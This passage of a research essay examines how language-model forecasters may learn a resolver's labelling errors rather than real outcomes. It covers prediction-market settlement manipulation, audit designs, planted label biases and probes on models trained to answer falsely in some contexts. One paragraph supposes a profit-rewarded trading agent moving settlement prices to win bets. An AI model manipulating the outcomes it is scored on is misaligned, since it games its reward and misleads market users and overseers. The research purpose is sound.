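*Future-as-Label* pairs a Qwen forecaster with a Gemini resolver, which avoids the most obvious source of shared errors, using one model family for both roles. But Hossain and colleagues found that judge models from different companies also share errors. No published experiment seems to compare training the same forecaster with a resolver from its own family and with one from another family. Market settlements could also reflect a model's assumptions. Kota cites OOTruthBot, a UMA system that resolves questions with about 90%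 accuracy for roughly half a cent each. If token holders relied on such a system when voting, the resulting labels could repeat a language model's mistakes.

### Moving a price or changing a source

Traders sometimes change the outcome they are betting on. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) examines Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts. After these contracts launched, bitcoin trading surged at settlement time, and the price often reversed sharply afterwards. The manipulators made large profits, mostly at the expense of small investors. The fifteen-minute contracts were largely unaffected, and the manipulation of the five-minute contracts disappeared once Polymarket began settling on a 60-second average price. The labels from manipulated contracts were still correct, because bitcoin had actually traded at the recorded prices.

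People can also affect a resolution by changing the source it relies on. On 15 November 2025, a war map from the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, showed a Russian advance on the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the advance vanished from the map after a bet relying on it resolved. The outlet suspects that somebody invented the advance to win money. The edit caused a resolution error only if the contract was about who held the city rather than what the map showed.

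### The Ukraine minerals vote

In March 2025, a Polymarket contract with about $7 million in trading volume asked whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. According to The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet’s resolution* (2025), the price of Yes rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although Ukraine had not officially agreed. Somebody had proposed Yes as the outcome, a challenger had objected, and UMA's token holders then voted for Yes. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, treat this as a settlement failure because there was no qualifying agreement and it was too early to resolve the market.

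Reports differ on how many votes the largest holder cast. *Governance Attack Strikes Polymarket* (2025) quotes a post by the crypto news account Wu Blockchain saying that the holder cast 5 million tokens from three accounts, or 25% of the votes. *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025), a CoinDesk article, describes one wallet with about 1.3 million tokens, which it estimates would have cost over $2 million.

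Even 25% wouldn't normally decide a vote. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, indicates that 65% is enough to pass. If that threshold applied in March, holders of at least another 40% of the votes must also have chosen Yes. Some may have done so because they expected Yes to win, since UMA penalises voters in the minority. The survey also found that the top five wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and the top 13 more than 65%.

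Nobody seems to have made a fortune from the ruling. The largest gain was about $55,000 and the largest loss about $73,000, according to the CoinDesk article. UMA's supporters denied there had been an attack. Polymarket conceded that the market had "resolved against the expectations of our users and our clarification", but refused refunds because it didn't consider this a "market failure". It said it was working with UMA to prevent a repeat.

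In May 2025, UMA began showing Polymarket's clarifications in its voting app so that every voter would have them before voting. It later let only approved proposers submit answers, though anyone could still dispute them. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month. The restriction targets premature proposals, which are common. Of the 3,323 past UMA votes that Liu and colleagues examined, 54% ended in a ruling of "too early". The restriction might have stopped the premature minerals proposal, but it doesn't limit the power of large token holders in a vote.

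For a model trained on old Polymarket questions, a manipulated ruling is a fixed label like any other, but it can be especially harmful. Liu and colleagues point out that a manipulator can buy shares in the losing answer when they are nearly worthless and then try to make that answer win. If this works, the label is wrong on a question where good forecasts were confident. On the minerals market, a forecast of 9% would have received a log score of −2.41 under the recorded Yes, compared with −0.09 under a No. Using the late price as a soft label wouldn't have helped, because the price had also reached 100%.

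A model could influence a ruling only if it could trade, vote or alter a source during online training or deployment. *Future-as-Label* and OpenForecaster reward models for the probabilities they state, so their models can't do any of these things. A trading agent rewarded for profit might earn more by moving a settlement price than by predicting it. No published study seems to report a language model doing this.

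### Making manipulation unprofitable

Liu and colleagues propose a settlement system in which voters risk losing more than they could gain from a false ruling. Proposals and challenges work much as they do at UMA. After a challenge, there are two stages:

1. Voters commit money, called stake, to the market. The vote goes ahead only if they commit enough. The result settles the market, but their stake stays locked.
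2. Anyone who believes the vote was wrong can pay a deposit to appeal to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer agrees, the voters who backed the false answer lose stake, which goes towards compensating users.

The system requires a total stake of at least $\pi/\alpha$, where $\pi$ is the most that manipulators could gain and $\alpha$ is the share of votes needed to control the result. If a false ruling could earn manipulators \$1 million and 65% of the votes would secure it, voters must stake about \$1.54 million in total, so manipulators would have to risk at least \$1 million. A further condition stops voters from counting the same money in full towards several markets. Liu and colleagues prove that manipulation can't be profitable in any market that meets both conditions.

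They tested the design in a simulation with data from 3,029 challenged Polymarket markets. In 24 of them, the possible gain was so large that even all of UMA's available stake would not have been enough. For 99% of the others, paying voters \$120 or less in total would have attracted enough stake if checking the evidence costs each voter about \$1. If it costs \$4, the total rises to about \$480.

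The proof assumes that somebody appeals every manipulated result and that the reviewer always judges it correctly. It also assumes that each question has one correct answer, so it doesn't cover disputes over wording. Liu and colleagues give the markets on Strategy's bitcoin sale and Zelensky's suit as examples of this limit.

A successful appeal penalizes the voters but doesn't reverse the settlement. A training set that copied the settled answer would therefore keep the wrong label unless its builders also collected the reviewer's findings.

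## Testing whether a model forecasts events or resolvers

The resolver that labels the training questions usually labels the test questions too, so a good test score doesn't show that a model forecasts events. On such a test, a forecaster that reports $r(x)$ beats one that reports $q(x)$ on average. To find out which of the two its model has learned, a team needs some outcomes from another source.

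### What wrong labels do to a test score

Suppose first that errors are random and equally common in both directions. Let $m_i=|p_i-y_i|$ be the distance between the forecast and the outcome on question $i$. The Brier loss is $m_i^2$ if the label is correct and $(1-m_i)^2$ if it is wrong, so with an error rate of $e$ the expected loss is

$$(1-e)\,m_i^2+e\,(1-m_i)^2=m_i^2+e\,(1-2m_i).$$

Averaging over the test set gives an expected recorded score of $B+e(1-2m)$, where $B$ is the true Brier score and $m$ is the mean distance.

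| Forecaster | $B$ | $m$ | Recorded score, $e=5\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every outcome | 0 | 0 | 0.0500 |
| Gives 10% to events with a 10% chance | 0.0900 | 0.180 | 0.1220 |
| Gives 14% to the same events | 0.0916 | 0.212 | 0.1204 |
| Gives 50% to everything | 0.2500 | 0.500 | 0.2500 |

A perfect forecaster scores $e$, and it would do slightly better (0.0475) by answering 95% and 5% instead of 100% and 0%. The two middle forecasters swap ranks, because 10% is the right forecast but 14% gets the better recorded score. This happens whenever the better forecaster has the smaller $m$ and its true lead is less than $2e$ times the difference in $m$. That threshold is 0.0032 here. At this error rate, a lead of 0.01 is reversed only if the better forecaster's $m$ is smaller by more than 0.1.

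A similar formula holds exactly for any set of mistakes, random or not. If a share $w$ of the labels is wrong and $m_w$ is the mean distance between the forecast and the true outcome on those questions, the recorded score is $B+w(1-2m_w)$. A model that has learned the resolver's systematic mistakes has a large $m_w$, because its forecasts on those questions lean towards the wrong label. Once $m_w$ passes 0.5, the mistakes improve the model's recorded score. In the sanctions example, the model gave a 20.6% probability to events that the resolver often missed. When the resolver misses an event that happened, the model's true loss is 0.63 but its recorded loss is only 0.04.

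Simulations that flip test labels at random can be too reassuring. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark of language models' safety in different countries, ran 1,000 such simulations and model rankings barely changed (the average rank correlation was at least 0.93), but the paper notes that this doesn't rule out systematic bias. Correcting real mistakes can also change scores more than rankings. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), accepting a corrected answer as well as the original on a sample of difficult images raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 points, but the old and new rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.90, where 1 means the same order. On a second image set, the models that judged the labels missed almost all the errors that an annotator found, so their corrections hardly changed the scores.

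There is some evidence that training and test data share the same mistakes. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SALUS* that 37% of the reference answers in the development set of BIRD, a database-query benchmark, are wrong. By their calculation, this makes it impossible to reliably distinguish the leading system from the next 20. They would expect a Kendall's tau of 0.41 between the rankings on the development set and BIRD's hidden test set if the test set had clean labels, but the actual figure was 0.66. One explanation is that both sets contain the same kinds of labelling error, which favour the same systems. Another is that the calculation overestimates the noise, because it assumes the worst case for each wrong answer.

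### Where an audit and the record disagree

The decisive test compares forecasts on questions where a careful audit contradicts the resolver. Checking whether those forecasts are closer to the audited outcome or the recorded one isn't enough, because an honest forecaster gives 40% to an event with a 40% chance. If the event happens but the resolver records that it didn't, that forecast is closer to the recorded outcome, even though the forecaster was predicting the event.

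A better test compares a model's forecasts for events that the resolver recorded with its forecasts for events that the resolver missed. If the model has learned nothing about the resolver's mistakes, and the missed events were no less likely than the others, its average forecast should be the same for both groups. Suppose half the questions in a test set are about well-reported events and half are about poorly reported ones, and every event has a 40% chance of happening. As in the sanctions example, the resolver misses 2% of the well-reported events that happen and 50% of the poorly reported ones.

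| Average forecast for events that happened | Recorded as Yes | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Model that forecasts events | 40% | 40% |
| Model that forecasts the record | 33% | 21% |

The events the resolver missed may well have been less likely than the ones it caught, which would create a gap even if the model weren't predicting the resolver. The team can allow for this by running the same comparison on the model from before training. If the gap widens during training, the model has probably learned something about the resolver. A model trained on audited labels would be a better reference, but much more expensive.

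### What the audit costs

With a 5% error rate, finding 100 disagreements requires checking about 2,000 questions. At the 13 minutes per question that Bosse and colleagues measured, this takes about 430 hours, or nearly eleven working weeks for one person.

This estimate is probably still too low, because half of the mistakes behind the 5% figure were on questions that should have been annulled, which have no outcome to compare with a forecast. Among answerable questions, the estimated error rate was about 3%, so finding 100 usable disagreements would take roughly 3,400 checks and 740 hours. The interval around that rate is wide, so the number of answerable questions needed could be anywhere from about 1,400 to about 16,000.

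The auditor will also make mistakes, and a 1% error rate would add about 20 false disagreements to the 100 real ones in a sample of 2,000. A second person could recheck all 120 in 26 hours, ideally without knowing which answer came from the resolver.

A smaller audit can detect a large bias. If forecasts for events that happened have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the average over 100 missed events has a standard error of 2.5 points, and the 12-point gap in the table would be clear. With 25 missed events the standard error is 5 points, and a gap of that size would probably still show. Finding 25 missed events takes about 500 questions and 108 hours at a 5% error rate, if missed events make up most of the errors.

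### Finding likely mistakes first

Checking questions with split votes may find more resolver errors than checking a random sample, but it won't reveal the mistakes the resolver makes consistently, which are the easiest for a model to learn. If the resolver got a fifth of Bosse and colleagues' 131 split questions wrong, checking them would find about 26 errors, compared with six or seven in a random sample of the same size.

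A team can fix this by sampling both groups at known rates. For example, it could check all 131 split questions and 369 of the 1,368 unanimous ones, then count each checked unanimous question 3.7 times in the averages. This takes the same 108 hours as a random audit of 500 questions, but finds more errors and still covers the mistakes the agents share.

Zhou and colleagues built a better screen, in which four language models each write their own database query and the system combines several signs of disagreement with the reference answer. On 200 hand-checked tasks, it flagged 86% of the wrong reference answers and 9% of the correct ones. If a screen worked equally well on forecasting questions with 5% errors, it would flag about 300 questions for every 100 real mistakes it caught, and checking them would take 65 hours instead of 430. Running the screen on BIRD's 1,534 tasks costs about \$50.

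A screen can still miss errors. The system caught only four of seven errors caused by inconsistent data, because all four models queried the same flawed database. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the pattern of many models' answers to flag suspicious questions. Hand inspection of these questions showed that mistakes in older datasets often reappear unchanged in newer benchmarks, whose builders had assumed the original labels were correct. An auditor of forecasting questions who relied on the article that misled the resolver would similarly repeat the resolver's mistake.

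### Training on one resolver and testing on another

A team with two resolvers could have both label all the training and test questions, train one forecaster on each resolver's labels, and score both forecasters against both sets of test labels. If each forecaster scored better against its own resolver's labels, it would have learned something specific to that resolver. *Future-as-Label*'s test on Metaculus questions partly followed this design, but it changed the questions as well as the resolver.

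Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) ran a fuller version of this test by accident in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, which compared AI models with the physics-based forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They used two standard records of past temperatures: ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and HRES-fc0, the starting state of the centre's high-resolution forecasts. The two often differ on extremes. In 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 record-breaking heat readings and HRES-fc0 contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both.

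The models' ranking depended on which dataset was used to score them. Two AI models tuned on HRES-fc0 clearly beat the physics-based forecasts when scored on HRES-fc0, but had worse Brier scores than those forecasts for record heat three days ahead when scored on ERA5. A third model, trained only on ERA5 and tested on 2020 data, showed the opposite pattern. The first two models did worse on ERA5 mostly because they had given high probabilities to heat records that existed only in HRES-fc0, which means they had learned to predict where HRES-fc0 would show extremes.

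The models had not necessarily learned mistakes from HRES-fc0, because it has finer detail over mountains and some of what they learned from it was real. Wessel and colleagues checked this against 5,778 weather stations, where the two models again beat the physics-based forecasts, by 7% and 10% on the Brier score for records three days ahead. Comparing two resolvers likewise shows only that a model has learned one resolver's tendencies, and a third source is needed to determine which resolver was right. That audit can be small because it needs to cover only the questions on which the resolvers disagree, but it will miss any mistakes that both make.

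### Why a corrected score isn't enough

Applying the error-corrected Brier score to the original test set is not a reliable way to tell whether a model forecasts events or resolvers. As Wessel and colleagues point out, the score assumes that the forecast and the recorded outcome are independent once the true outcome is known. A model that predicts the resolver's mistakes violates this assumption.

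In the half-and-half example above, the resolver's average error rates are $e_0=1\%$ and $e_1=26\%$. Under a score corrected with these averages, the best forecast for a poorly reported event is 27%. The model that forecasts the record gives 20.6%, so it still scores better than the honest model, which gives 40%. Wessel and colleagues estimated separate error rates for ten ranges of forecast probability. This gives an unbiased estimate of the true score, but the resulting rule is no longer proper. A forecasting team could do the same only if it had enough audited questions in every range.

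Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, correct the score differently, by averaging it over the possible true outcomes given the recorded one. They prove that this correction never has a higher variance than the earlier one. However, it needs a prior probability for the true outcome, and using the overall rate of Yes for every question would distort the score. If 30% of events happen and errors are 5% each way, a Yes label implies an 89% chance that the event happened, and a No label implies a 2% chance. For events that had a 90% chance of happening, these values average 77%, so the score would favour forecasts that are far too low.

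### Planting a known bias

A team can avoid the audit by creating the resolver's mistakes itself. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI did this for ordinary classification tasks in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). To study whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, they used a small model in place of the person. They trained the small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. Their main measure was the large model's improvement over the small one, as a fraction of its improvement when trained on correct labels.

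GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. Large models recovered only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. They also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker than the model learning from it, accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data.

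The experiments in which Burns and colleagues planted errors in the labels are more relevant here. They made several sets of labels with the same number of mistakes but different patterns. The large model often kept improving throughout training when the mistakes were random, but it started copying them much sooner when they all fell on the longest questions. In the most extreme test, every question included the small model's answer, which made copying trivial, and the share of the performance gap recovered fell to 0.2%, from around 20% on the original tasks.

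They also tried rewarding the large model for confidence in its own predictions, which raised recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% when the two models differed most in size. This wouldn't suit forecasting, because it would push a correct 70% forecast towards certainty. A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), covers calibration as well as accuracy. It concludes that the supervisor must be well calibrated, and warns against training for too long on the supervisor's labels.

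A forecasting version could use 5,000 questions that a program can resolve from official data. Suppose each event has a 40% chance and 500 of the questions are about sanctions. The team trains three models:

- The first gets a No label for half of the sanctions events that happened, about 100 in all.
- The second gets the same number of false No labels, spread at random over all the events that happened.
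- The third gets correct labels.

On new sanctions questions, a model that learned the planted bias would forecast about 20%, the second about 38% and the third about 40%. The team could measure this without waiting for the new questions to resolve. It could also vary the number of sanctions questions to find out how many examples a model needs to learn the bias. No published study seems to have run this experiment with a forecaster. The experiment's main weakness is that a rule based on topic may be easier to learn than a real resolver's habits, so the team should also plant biases that depend on subtler features, such as how many earlier articles mention the event.

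### Looking for the truth inside the model

A model that reports the resolver's likely answer might still represent a better estimate of the event internally. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. Using eight base models and 12 datasets, they trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, the models learned to accept sums whose first digit was one too high when the prompt contained Bob.

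They then trained probes (simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input) on Alice's questions and applied them to Bob's. The best probe recovered 89% of the difference in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than its training questions. A separate detector, trained only on Alice's easy questions, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95.

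But these models had learned the correct answers in Alice's contexts, and a forecaster trained on a single resolver has no such contexts. A team could create them by tagging audited questions during training and then asking for forecasts under that tag. This resembles the models of individual raters described earlier, and it requires enough audited questions for the model to learn how tagged and untagged questions differ. A probe also can't find a better estimate of an event's probability than the model has formed.

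Methods that use no labels seem less reliable for this purpose. One such method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a feature that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. When Mallen and colleagues trained it on a mixture of Alice's and Bob's questions, it recovered only 15% of the gap on Bob's hard questions. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) notes that CCS can find a feature more prominent than truth, and tests a wider range of methods on datasets with such features.

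*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a label-free method that reached 80% accuracy on a task where people score an estimated 60%, matching the result of training on correct labels. The method did no better than guessing when the "better" poem was defined as the one that mentioned the sun, because nothing in what the model had learned about good poems favours the sun. This limitation could be useful in forecasting, because the method probably wouldn't reproduce a resolver's arbitrary habits either. But a model may already have learned a bias towards well-reported events from news articles, and a label-free method could easily preserve it.

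### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

A team with a fixed budget has to choose between automated and audited labels. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice for classification, assuming that a correct label costs \$1 and an unreliable one from a small model costs 10 cents. They trained a larger model first on the unreliable labels and then on the correct ones. Buying only unreliable labels worked best with budgets up to about \$64, and buying only correct ones worked best above about \$1,000. Between those budgets, a mixture worked best. At \$257, the best mixture had about 90% unreliable labels and gave 77% accuracy. Using the correct labels on the examples the model was least certain about raised this to 79%.

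Cheap labels are probably the better choice over a much wider range of budgets for forecasting than for classification, because even a correct resolution is only one random outcome. A thousand audited questions would therefore teach a forecaster much less than a thousand correct labels teach a classifier. The audited questions may be more useful for measuring the resolver's error rates in different categories than for training, and the team could then use those rates to correct the cheap labels.

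Choosing the questions with the most uncertain forecasts also makes less sense. A 50% forecast may just mean that the event is unpredictable, in which case its label is no more likely to be wrong than any other.

### Consistency checks

Consistency checks don't need outcomes. If a model gives 50% to an event and 60% to its negation, at least one forecast must be wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested ten logical rules of this kind. One is that an event can't be more likely than another event it implies. Another is that the probability of two events both happening must equal the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first.

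They measured violations by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For an event and its negation, with forecasts $a$ and $b$, this is

$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right),$$

which is zero when $a+b=1$ and about 0.01 for forecasts of 50% and 60%. They counted anything from 0.01 upwards as a failure.

More consistent models generally had better Brier scores, with correlations above 0.9 for some consistency rules. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to satisfy particular rules, the forecasts broke other rules as often as before, and their Brier scores didn't improve. The Brier scores compare forecasts with recorded resolutions, some of them made by a language-model search service with an error rate below 5% in the researchers' tests. The correlations therefore don't show whether consistent models are better at predicting the events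 or the recorded resolutions.

The checks can expose some resolver errors. Suppose ten candidates each have a 10% chance of winning an election, and a resolver answers a separate question about each one, with an independent 5% chance of error in either direction. A model that learned from many such labels would give each candidate 14%, for a total of 140%. Unequal error rates can also keep the forecasts for an event and its negation from adding up to 100%. With $e_0=1\%$ and $e_1=15\%$ on both versions of a question, they add up to 86%.

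A resolver that contradicts itself less often is harder to catch. Suppose a resolver never hears about half of all sanctions announcements but answers every question correctly on the basis of those it does hear about:

| Question | True chance | Chance in the record |
|---|---|---|
| At least five names added | 40% | 20% |
| Fewer than five names added | 60% | 80% |
| At least ten names added | 20% | 10% |
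| At least ten, given at least five | 50% | 50% |

A model that learned the last column would pass every relevant check. Its first two forecasts add up to 100%, it gives ten names a lower probability than five, and its 10% forecast equals 20% times 50%. But it would give both kinds of announcement half their true probability. If a resolver's answers never contradict each other, $r$ is a coherent set of probabilities, so no logical rule can distinguish it from $q$.
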